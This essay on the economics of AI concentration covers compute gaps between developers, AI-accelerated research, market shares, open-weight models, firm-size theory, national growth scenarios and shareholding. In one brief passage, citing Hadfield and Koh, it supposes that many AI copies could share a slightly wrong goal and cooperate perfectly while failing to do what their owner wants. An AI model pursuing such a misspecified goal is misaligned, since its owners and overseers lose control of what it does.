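Gundlach and colleagues imagined two developers that both start with $1,000 of compute, about 10^20 operations. The follower spends $1,000 on every new model, while the leader multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. For both developers, better chips provide 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective each year. The follower's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold.

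| Years | Leader's compute, as a multiple of the follower's | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | 46 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years. It then has to shrink, because it can't exceed the follower's reducible loss, which is approaching zero. With the 2020 exponent, the peak would come after nine or ten years.

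The follower catches up only because it shares in everyone's progress. If the leader kept all algorithmic improvements to itself, the follower's effective compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year. The gap would then peak at 0.55 after about six years and still be 0.30 after 20.

People who use models instead of training them should catch up sooner. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year, the slowest of several estimates. At that rate, a user with a fixed budget can run a much better model each year, until the budget covers the best one available.

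The data support this part of the argument better than the part about training. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (word fragments) had nearly caught up with the best models at any price by 2025. To study training, Gundlach and colleagues had to use model size as a rough substitute for compute. The gap between small models and the best models seemed to be constant or growing, and they called the evidence inconclusive. Scores on the test also can't exceed 100%, so they tend to bunch together as models improve, whether or not the models' other abilities converge.

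### Accuracy and length of task

A year later, the same researchers and two co-authors qualified the argument in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They proved that a gap eventually disappears on any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On a measure without a ceiling, under mild conditions, the gap disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C. Squaring C adds only 0.69 to log log C, so most unbounded measures that people care about will show a lasting gap.

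The gap between two AI models can shrink on one measure of ability and grow on another. Suppose the leader makes a mistake on 0.1% of the steps in a task and the follower on 0.2%, and one mistake ruins the task. The leader completes 99% of ten-step tasks and the follower 98%. The longest tasks they complete at least half the time have about 693 steps for the leader and 346 for the follower. If both then cut their mistakes tenfold, the gap in completion rate on ten-step tasks falls from 1 percentage point to 0.1, while the gap in task length grows from about 350 steps to 3,500.

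Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI's work every few hours and wants each piece to be right, so cheaper models will eventually be good enough. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task and will keep benefiting from better models.

The same distinction applies to the compute used to run a model. Longer reasoning cannot raise a test score above its maximum, but task length has no such limit. Even so, Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that longer reasoning brings sharply diminishing returns on the task-length measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

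### Being better and being best

A lasting gap does not by itself imply increasing returns. Suppose a leader has ten times a rival's compute, so the rival has 9.1% of their combined compute. If mistakes fall in proportion to reducible loss and the leader errs on 0.01% of steps, the rival errs on 0.0143%.

| What determines the payoff | Leader | Rival | Rival's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on ten-step tasks | 99.90% | 99.86% | 50% |
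| Length of task completed half the time | 6,930 steps | 4,850 steps | 41% |
| Task length × number of copies running | 69,300 (10 copies) | 4,850 (1 copy) | 6.5% |
| Having the better model | Whole prize | Nothing | 0% |

Under the first two payoffs, which depend on absolute capability, the rival gets far more than its proportional share. In the third row, compute is used for both a better model and more copies of it, so output grows as C^1.155, a mild case of increasing returns. A rival that could rent the leader's model at cost would get back to a 9.1% share.

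The last payoff depends on rank, as in a tournament. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract awarded to the highest-scoring model. Chess shows both kinds of payoff. A cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so more compute adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat people. But the phone will still usually lose to a stronger chess program.

Luck reduces the effect of rank on who wins. In several board games, researchers have found that a program's strength rises as a power of its training compute, and that its chance of winning follows Tullock's contest formula with the same exponent. Many uses of AI in conflict work like this. A model that can reliably reproduce a known software flaw may be enough against a target with no defences, but against a defender who also uses AI, the outcome depends on which side has the better tools.

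### Training costs and the number of developers

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, argue that the market will become more concentrated because training is a large fixed cost, running the finished model costs little by comparison, and one model can serve many industries. They cite an estimate that Google spent $130 million on compute to train Gemini Ultra in 2023, and that spending on the leading models was growing about threefold a year. At that rate, a leading model would cost about $4 billion to train in 2026.

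They argue that this reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. Suppose customers pay $10 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer spends $1 billion a year on training. The market can support ten developers. If training costs triple each year for two years while the surplus doubles each year, the market can support only four.

Revenue has grown faster than that. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. If training costs still grow about threefold a year, the market can support more developers than before. But each developer needs billions of dollars, so the extra room helps large holders not yet in the market more than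 small ones.

Korinek and Vipra think network effects are much weaker for AI models than for social networks, because a user gains little directly when others join. Data from users can improve a model and so attract more users, but they do not think this is the main source of improvement.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Korinek and Vipra's most serious concern is an "intelligence feedback loop". A developer with better internal models than its rivals can use them to build its next generation faster. If progress does not become too difficult, the leader could keep widening its lead.

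The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

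The size of the effect is uncertain. Analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models gave 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible reasons for this lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

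Anthropic's staff were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

Faster research changes shares only if rivals can't speed up as well. Suppose a leader is three months ahead and doubles its pace for a year. If the follower keeps the old pace, the lead grows to 15 months of progress at that pace. If the follower can buy equally good tools and also doubles its pace, the lead stays at three months of progress, which the follower can now cover in six weeks.

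So far, no developer has taken a clear lead with its released models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, and that Google was closer to the top than at any time since February. The index would not show a lead in models that a company uses only internally.

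### Competition for customers

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines data from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, with records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of models. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter use at some point in 2025. None of the ten most popular models in December had been released by February. The price of a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, fell about 1,000-fold in two years.

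Most customers did not use the best model. In December 2025, the best model scored over 0.7 on a capability index, but about 90% of use went to models that scored 0.6 or less. The average score of the models used was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. For many tasks, customers apparently wanted a model that was good enough at a low price, which limited the payoff to being the best.

The market was more concentrated within each kind of use than as a whole, because different developers led in different uses. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000, equivalent to a market of two or three equal firms, and translation scored nearly 8,000. Akimitsu's figure of about 1,150 for model usage therefore understates how much some groups of customers depend on one developer.

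Evidence on multihoming, the use of several competing models, is mixed. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that popular programming and chat apps each used several models. But an app combines the choices of many users, who may prefer different models. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, yet most of these firms sent over 90% of their requests to a single model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this pattern as experimentation.

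Customers may also stay loyal to a developer while switching between its models. Fradkin found that use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but use of rival companies' models did not obviously fall. Customers on OpenRouter probably switch more readily than most, because the service exists to make switching easy and attracts many start-ups and programmers.

Revenue has also shifted between companies. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models, had 69% of the generative AI market at the end of 2023. Todd finds that OpenAI's revenue has since grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. By August 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026). The early leader lost market share, but much of it went to another very large company.

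### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it without paying for the training. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same capability score. Many companies can offer the same open model, and they compete on price. Even so, open models' share of OpenRouter use fell from 45% in August 2025 to 25% in December, perhaps because the scores don't measure some differences that customers care about.

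Open models have since become more useful. Cloutier and colleagues judge that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro as 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December 2026. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM 5.3 level with the best proprietary models of six to seven months earlier.

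The disadvantage from a delay depends on how fast the best models improve. If the length of task they can complete doubles every four months, a model 93 days behind can handle tasks about 59% as long. If it doubles every two months, the model can handle tasks only about 35% as long. The same delay can therefore become a greater disadvantage as progress accelerates. If the payoff depends on rank, any delay may be too long.

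Small holders also rely on someone else to pay for training and then publish the model. They can still use an open model they have already downloaded, but its developer can keep the next one closed.

### Chips and data centres

Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running more copies takes more chips, which are much harder to copy and whose supply is more concentrated. The cloud companies that host most large training runs score 1,410 on Akimitsu's index, equivalent to a market of seven equal firms. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly, comes from essentially three companies and scores 4,174. US competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors.

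Competition among model developers therefore does not guarantee competition among their suppliers. Like Intel, Google competes with its customers. It designs AI chips and rents computing power to other developers, but it also sells models that rival theirs.

Governments can also restrict access to chips. Fogelson and colleagues argue that on measures with a ceiling, such restrictions only delay a rival, provided its effective compute keeps growing exponentially. On unbounded measures, the restrictions can maintain a lasting gap. They also limit how many copies of a model a rival can run, so a country with the best open-weight model but a tenth as many chips as another country could do only about a tenth as much work with it.

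## What has limited the size of organisations, and whether AI removes the limit

A holder with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of an AI model, but it gets ten times as much done only if the copies work well together. People in large organisations often struggle to do this, which is one reason a firm with economies of scale doesn't keep growing until it is the only one left.

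### Why one firm does not do everything

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist when people could trade with one another. He answered that trading has costs, because people have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer can instead sign a single contract with a worker, who agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

Coase then asked the opposite question, "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?" He suggested that organising becomes more expensive as a firm grows. Managers make more mistakes about where to use people and machines, especially when the work is varied or spread across many places. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm.

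New technology can move this boundary either way. The telephone made it cheaper both to manage distant workers and to deal with distant suppliers. Coase noted that if the telephone reduces the cost of trading more than it reduces the cost of organising, firms will shrink.

Conflicting interests account for part of the cost of organising. An employee may hide mistakes or pursue promotion at the firm's expense, and monitoring takes time and money. Economists call this the principal–agent problem, where the principal wants something done and the agent does it.

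Information also gets lost, even among people who want the same thing. In an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, 18 people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's version, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Oliver Williamson used this experiment in a 1967 theory of firm size, which is quoted at length in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015). Williamson assumed that only a fraction of a manager's intentions survives each step down the hierarchy. The table shows how much reaches the bottom if each manager supervises ten people.

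| Workers at the bottom | Steps from the top | If 80% survives each step | If 90% survives | If 99% survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 64% | 81% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 41% | 66% | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 26% | 53% | 94% |

If ten times as many workers do nine times as much useful work, strong economies of scale could outweigh the loss in work per person. Managers who could each supervise 1,000 people equally well would also help, because an organisation of a million workers would then need only two levels of management.

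Economists have disputed how far this mechanism limits the size of firms. Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that hierarchy need not limit a firm's size if workers can't tell when someone is monitoring them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject that argument and claim that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. Their evidence is a computer simulation, so it shows the idea is coherent but doesn't measure how quickly real firms lose control.

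Friedrich Hayek gave another reason in 1945, in an argument against central planning. Much useful knowledge is local, such as a shopkeeper's sense of what the neighbours will buy, and the people who have it may be unable to put it into words. Even if all of it could reach headquarters, no single mind could process it.

### A company of copies

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can, would remove most of these costs. If all of a company's workers were copies of one AI, each trying to do what the chief executive wants, they would have no careers of their own to advance and could expect honest answers from each other. Fixed costs and network effects would still give larger companies an advantage, but conflicts of interest would no longer limit their size.

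Dai adds that monopolies in different industries could merge and stop overcharging each other. Suppose one company is the only maker of a part and another is the only maker of a machine that uses it. The only cost either company has is what the second pays for the part, and customers buy 100 − P machines at price P. As separate companies, the first charges 50 for the part and the second charges 75 for the machine. They sell 25 machines and make a combined profit of 1,875. If they merged, they would charge 50 for the machine, sell 50 machines and make 2,500. Among human companies, the extra cost of managing a larger organisation may cancel out this gain.

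Judging by output alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run an entire economy. Dai thought it plausible that some countries would nationalise their productive resources, put one AGI in charge, perhaps under a single leader, and then outcompete countries that refused. Many people in the West supported central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake theirs. Dai cited this both as a precedent for such competitive pressure and as a warning about predicting the future from theory.

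Nick Bostrom had made a similar point in *Superintelligence*, that an AI would have no disgruntled employees for rivals to poach or bribe. Carl Shulman had considered organisations of computer emulations of human brains. Dai expects these to stay smaller than organisations of AGI copies, because choosing the best person to emulate for each job would bring in people with different values, whereas copies of an AGI could learn different jobs and keep the same values.

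All of this depends on the AI doing what its owner wants. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares training an AI to writing an employment contract, because a developer can't specify everything it wants, just as a contract can't cover every situation. A thousand copies with the same slightly wrong goal might cooperate perfectly with one another and still not do what their owner wants.

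### Objections to a single system

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that conflicting interests were the main problem. In his experience of large companies, his aims didn't conflict with the company's, but the company's plan was too large and complex for him to understand easily. Loyal copies could have the same difficulty. Williamson had likewise written that managers lose control even when their subordinates share their objectives.

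Dai replied that a huge company could run each division like a separate firm, an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, and intervene only where coordination was worth the trouble. The company should then do at least as well as the separate firms would. Shah objected that divisions would no longer compete with outside firms, so it would be harder to tell which ones performed well. Separate accounts would reveal a division that was losing money, but a division with no competitors might be inefficient unnoticed. By the end of the exchange, Shah thought that conflicts of interest were significantly more important than the other costs. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had said that even people with identical values can coordinate badly.

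The essay *What fully automated firms will look like* is more optimistic about communication. It imagines millions of AI copies that share everything they learn without losing detail or context. If 99.9% of a manager's intentions survived each step in Williamson's model, more than 99% would reach the bottom of an organisation with a million workers. But even if messages arrive intact, each copy still has to work out which of millions of them matter to its job.

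The researcher Eric Drexler has argued that a set of specialised AI systems might also outperform one general system. Dai answers that specialised systems with different aims would bring back the principal–agent problem. The outcome depends on whether the gains from specialisation exceed the losses from conflict, and today's organisations of human specialists suggest that the gains can be large.

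Copies also share failures. Suppose 100 companies each have a 1% chance of a disastrous error in any year. If the errors are independent, on average one company fails each year and the others can replace it. If all 100 rely on copies of one AI with the same flaw, they have a 1% chance of all failing together each year, and a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a century.

Shared ways of thinking could slow innovation too. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Phil Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He calls the similarity of today's AI copies a severe limitation, but expects developers to overcome it eventually because artificial neural networks are much easier to alter than human brains. Dai's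 argument requires only that copies want the same things, so it is compatible with copies that think differently.

Larger countries and companies may still have an advantage even if everyone can obtain equally good AI and reorganise in the same way. Equal access removes only the advantages that come from having better AI. If output is proportional to resources raised to the power of 1.1, two holders with 60% and 40% of the resources produce 61% and 39% of the output. This departure from proportionality is small, but it could grow if each holder reinvests its output.

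Law may stop companies from merging long before they reach their most efficient size. Dai suspects that competition law doesn't clearly forbid mergers between monopolies in different industries, but Shah expects regulators to follow the spirit of the law and block such mergers. Shah therefore worries more about governments, which can change the law, than about companies.

### Central control and shared standards

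Whether AI favours central control also depends on whether local knowledge can be transferred. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) models Hayek's argument with a headquarters and local managers who each run one asset, such as a café. If the managers' knowledge can't be transferred, they should own the cafés, because ownership gives them a stronger incentive to learn what local customers want.

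If AI can record that knowledge and send it to headquarters, central ownership may produce more. The model guarantees this when

λ > (N/K)·(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

where K is the number of cafés whose information headquarters can process. Coordination with other cafés multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and α is the fraction of the uncoordinated value that the manager could obtain without headquarters. With 100 cafés and α = 0.1, a headquarters that can process information from only ten needs λ to be above 11. If AI lets it process all 100, λ needs to be only slightly above 1.1.

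Some retailers centralised long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to give away samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research showing that the share of US retail sales and employment held by single-shop businesses fell from about half to a third between 1977 and 2007. These examples fit the theory, but they are weak evidence about the effect of AI because chains had other advantages, such as cheaper bulk purchasing.

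Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to remain local. Machines may handle rare situations badly because they have little data about them. Signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover there has to make some decisions itself. Laws may also require a human to decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think these exceptions will cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

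AI could instead make it easier to buy from other firms, as Coase's telephone example suggests. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, point out that connecting 100 suppliers to each other takes 4,950 connections, while connecting each of them to a shared standard takes only 100. They predict that large firms will break up into specialists where knowledge changes quickly, customers can switch systems cheaply and a common standard is possible. Fields that need a lot of capital or have strong network effects may become more concentrated.

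Klein and Wieczorek's conclusion holds only if the cost of checking a task rises more slowly than the number of suppliers. If every new combination of suppliers needs its own tests, a single company may still be cheaper. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of arrangement, so they have a commercial interest in the prediction.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use nearly the same arithmetic to argue for a headquarters, since a central office also replaces many separate connections. A hub saves effort in both cases, but for small holders it matters a great deal whether the hub is an open standard or a company that can exclude them.

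### Too many researchers for one problem

Adding more loyal copies may still not raise output in proportion. A holder that doubles every input to a factory can make at least twice as many goods, because it can build a second identical factory. But if it doubles its research staff and both teams do the same work, it learns almost nothing extra. Trammell describes a robot factory whose owner wants to double its productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they have to find improvements, then install them, then test them.

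Trammell proposes that research is limited by either researchers or "parallelization technology" (the tools for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results), whichever is scarcer. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share experiment logs. Many more researchers may therefore be able to work usefully at once, but their number would still be finite.

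This ceiling could protect smaller holders. Suppose one company can run a million AI researchers and another can run 200,000, but only 100,000 can usefully work on a problem at once. Both companies then progress on it at the same rate. If better tools raise the ceiling to 500,000, the larger company can use two and a half times as many researchers on the problem as the smaller one. Under either ceiling, the larger company can also put its spare researchers to work on other problems, so the protection applies mainly where one problem matters most.

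Nobody has measured the limit well. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

AI could also remove one way that small firms get started. Human researchers sometimes leave a leading laboratory and found a competitor, taking their knowledge with them. Trammell presumes that AIs that do research will not be tempted to do this.

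### How large the gains from size might be

In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell said that economists generally find only small gains from specialisation beyond the size of a small city or small country. A city can support many kinds of restaurant, while a town of 100 people can support only one. But if much larger economies were far more productive, similar countries would gain a great deal by trading with each other, and estimates put the gains from trade between the United States and Canada at perhaps a few per cent of GDP.

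Effects of that size barely disturb proportional influence. If a tenfold increase in size raises output per unit of resources by 3%, a holder with 1% of resources competing against a single holder with the other 99% would produce 0.94% of the output.

Trammell doubts that the gains will always stop at roughly the size of a present-day city. His theory is that people need time to invent new specialisations. Medieval universities had only a few kinds of scholar, and adding more scholars would mostly have duplicated work until someone developed fields such as molecular biology. Populations and cities have grown so quickly in the past century that many possible specialisations may not exist yet. Better technology could therefore extend increasing returns to larger sizes without further population growth.

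He sees long working hours as another sign of increasing returns. In some professions, a person who works 80 hours a week earns between two and four times as much as someone who works 40. One explanation is that a project goes better when one mind understands all of it. The number of hours a person can work limits how large a project they can understand, but a larger AI might understand a much larger one.

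Trammell takes this idea to an extreme by comparing one computer the size of Jupiter with two half that size. If communication between separate minds is a serious bottleneck, the two smaller computers together could be worth much less than the large one. Suppose a computer's value is proportional to its size raised to the power of 1.5. Each smaller computer is then worth 35% as much as the large one, and the two together are worth 71% as much.

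Two owners with half a Jupiter each would do better on average by holding a lottery for the whole planet. Each would have a 50% chance of the full value instead of a guaranteed 35% of it. Christiano thought this kind of lottery could help humans pool their influence, although the loser would end up with nothing.

Even these returns would eventually stop increasing. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so its distant parts could not work closely together, and Trammell expects roughly constant returns at that scale. But that limit would be far too high to protect any holder on Earth.

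### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country might pull ahead even without a more efficient organisation if AI made larger economies grow faster. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, examined this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He assumed that AI and robots could do all work, so that an economy could turn its output into more labour and so into still more output. Each isolated economy would then follow the growth equation with a = 1, and the largest would outgrow the others.

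The assumption that growth accelerates is contested. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ran a simple simulation in which automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to runaway growth, or a "singularity", within six years. In Trammell's analysis, however, growth might stop accelerating if the tools for coordinating research improved too slowly.

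Countries that trade freely share the benefits of a larger economy, so what matters is the size of the trading bloc. Suppose the United States has 25% of world output and cuts itself off, while all other countries continue to trade with each other. By the time their combined economy has grown tenfold, the US share has fallen to 4.5%. A leader that wants to outgrow everyone else therefore needs more than half of world output at the start. If it starts with 70%, its share is about 93% by the time it has grown tenfold.

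Davidson thinks AI could take the United States from about 25% to 70%, by analogy with Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution. He is most unsure whether the country could then stop technology from spreading. Other countries could copy its inventions, and American companies would want to sell AI services to foreign factories. Preventing this would take a large, coordinated effort.

Cutting off trade would also be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson suggests that a leader might accept a temporary loss or separate its economy gradually. A bloc could do this more easily than a single country, though it might later split. The United States and its allies already have more than half of world output, and Davidson thinks the most likely route is for these countries to extend their export controls on AI chips.

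A single company would find it much harder. In Davidson's example, the company has a temporary monopoly on advanced AI and $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. After nine months, it would have $512 trillion if its capital doubled every month, but only about $1.7 trillion if doubling took a year, as he originally estimated for the period just after AGI. He later judged faster doubling more plausible, because AI might improve rapidly before the company began to build.

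## Shareholding as a way to share in large-scale returns

If a company did outgrow the rest of the economy, its shareholders' wealth would grow with it, even if they owned only a single share. A company's growth may depend on its size, but all shares of the same class earn the same percentage return. A small investor can therefore earn a very large company's rate of return by owning a small part of it.

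Suppose a stock market consists of one large company worth $900 billion, which grows by 20% a year, and many small companies worth $100 billion together, which grow by 5% a year. Someone who owns a millionth of every company has $1 million. After ten years, the companies are worth $5,735 billion and this person has $5.7 million, still a millionth of the total. They didn't need to know whether large companies grow faster than small ones to keep that share. Someone who put $1 million into only the small companies has $1.6 million, and their share of the total has fallen by 72%.

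For this to work, the fast-growing company has to sell shares to the public, and small buyers have to face the same percentage costs as large ones. A fixed fee of $50 a year takes 5% of a $1,000 investment but only 0.005% of a $1 million investment.

An investor's return also depends on the share price they pay. If everyone knew how fast the large company would grow, and investors were content with 7% a year, they would immediately bid its value up from $900 billion to about $2,830 billion. Existing owners would more than triple their money. Later buyers would miss that gain and earn 7% a year, the same as other shareholders from then on.

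### Returns on large and small portfolios

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that the rich earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) recounts one of his examples, the largest US university endowments, which earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010. Piketty attributed these returns to better managers and a wider choice of investments.

Fagereng and co-authors found in 2020 that returns rise with wealth in Norway, which has some of the best data on household wealth. *Asset Allocation and Returns in the Portfolios of the Wealthy* (Balloch and Richers, 2023) attributes the higher returns partly to richer Norwegians taking more risk and partly to financial sophistication and talent.

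Balloch and Richers found a weaker relationship in the United States, using wealth managers' records of about 180,000 investors from 2016 to 2022. Those with less than $3 million earned an average of 3.88% a year, and those with more than $100 million earned 4.33%. If those returns lasted 50 years, a dollar invested by the richer group would grow to 1.24 times as much as a dollar invested by the other.

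The median investor in these records had $600,000, so the records provide little information about poorer households. Balloch and Richers cite a survey-based estimate that the richest 1% of Americans earned 8.25% a year between 1990 and 2019, while the bottom 90% earned less than 4%. At those rates, the richest 1% would multiply their money almost elevenfold in 30 years, and the bottom 90% little more than threefold.

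The US stock market returned an average of 11.1% a year from 2016 to 2022. A small saver who held only a stock index fund would have earned far more than the average investor with over $100 million. However, the saver would have taken more risk, and the period was unusually good for shares.

Investors can earn higher returns either by taking more risk or by having more money to invest. Suppose cash pays 1% and shares pay 6% on average. Someone with 80% of their money in shares and the rest in cash can expect 5%, and someone with 50% in shares can expect 3.5%. The second person could also move to 80%, although a poorer household may have good reason to avoid losses. But if a fund pays more for the same risk and accepts only investments above $5 million, small savers cannot invest in it.

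Balloch and Richers found that the richest investors held about 80% of their wealth in risky assets, compared with 70% for the least wealthy, and also earned slightly more for the risk they took. This extra return came from "alternative" investments such as private equity, which buys companies not listed on the stock market. Returns on publicly traded shares and bonds did not rise significantly with wealth.

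The rich spread their money over more alternative investments, but did not pick individual ones with better risk-adjusted returns. Once Balloch and Richers controlled for the number of investments, wealth no longer had a statistically significant effect on risk-adjusted returns from alternatives. Minimum investments make it hard for small savers to diversify like this. The richest group also earned 0.8 percentage points more than the least wealthy on the same investment held on the same date, perhaps because of lower fees or better timing.

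### Start-ups and the richest 0.5%

Diversification is especially important when investing in start-ups. Suppose 100 start-ups each accept investments of at least $10,000. One will return 300 times the money and the others will fail. An investor with $1 million can put $10,000 into each and is sure to triple it. An investor with $10,000 can choose only one, and has a 99% chance of losing everything.

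Many people can't invest in start-ups. To avoid triggering securities regulation, US start-ups generally accept individual investors only if those investors have more than $1 million besides their home, or an income above $200,000. *Private Capital Markets and Inequality* (Gocmen, Martínez-Toledano and Mittal, 2026) found that such people supplied 2% of US start-ups' funding in 2004 and 6% in 2022. By then, the investments they had made since 2004 were worth $327 billion, almost twice what the same money would have been worth in a public stock index.

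They estimate that these extra returns explain 26% of the growth in the richest 0.5%'s share of US wealth between 2010 and 2022. This figure is from the May 2026 version of the study, and estimates differ between versions. It also depends on their use of funding-round prices to value the start-ups, which investors may not be able to get when they sell. A few very successful companies account for the high average return.

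The study also used a tax change to test whether wealthy investors help companies stay private. From 2009, the US government expanded a tax exemption for profits on shares in certain small companies. Eligible companies became 5.2 percentage points more likely to remain active private companies. New investors also raised the value of earlier investors' stakes, and the earlier investors responded by investing more, so the gains from access to private companies can compound.

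### If capital replaces labour

Most people can currently make up for low investment returns with wages. Trammell and Patel argue that AI could end this. Machines have so far needed workers, so when the rich accumulated more capital, returns on it fell and wages rose. If AI and robots could do all work, nearly all income would go to the owners of capital, and small differences in their returns would keep widening the gaps between them.

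They expect private ownership to make those differences larger. Private companies' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, which they attribute mainly to the growing importance of assets such as unpublished technology. Outsiders find these hard to value, and a company that explains its technology to the public may lose its advantage. If wealth became extremely concentrated, companies would also have less reason to go public, because most people would have little money to invest.

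Even with equal returns, small holders' share of wealth would shrink if they had to live on their capital, because living costs work like the fixed annual cost of staying in business. Suppose capital earns 10% a year and every family spends $50,000. In the long run, a family's $1 million grows as though it had started at $500,000 with no expenses, so its size relative to a billionaire's fortune falls by about half. A family with $400,000 runs out of money after 16 years.

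Shareholding also does not help people who own no shares. Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans had none in 2022, and that about a quarter had no wealth or were in debt. Among the poorest half, homes make up about half of all wealth, and an ordinary house does not become more productive when AI improves.

Several commentators have challenged the argument. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes both that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic arguments about AI often depend on unstated and false assumptions.

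The question about labour matters more for small savers. Trammell and Patel accept that wages could take a larger share of income if some essential work still needed people. Poor access to private companies would then do less harm. They also accept that AI might narrow the gap in returns by making private companies easier to value and small savings cheaper to combine.

### Which AI companies the public can buy

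Trammell and Patel's example of a company closed to ordinary savers was Elon Musk's xAI. Within six months, SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed on the stock market. It raised roughly $75 billion in June at a valuation near $1.77 trillion, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX is being fast-tracked into major stock indexes* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) reports that Anthropic followed in November and raised a record $81.3 billion. OpenAI is still private but expects to be ready to list in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). Savers can also buy shares in Google's parent company and in Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI.

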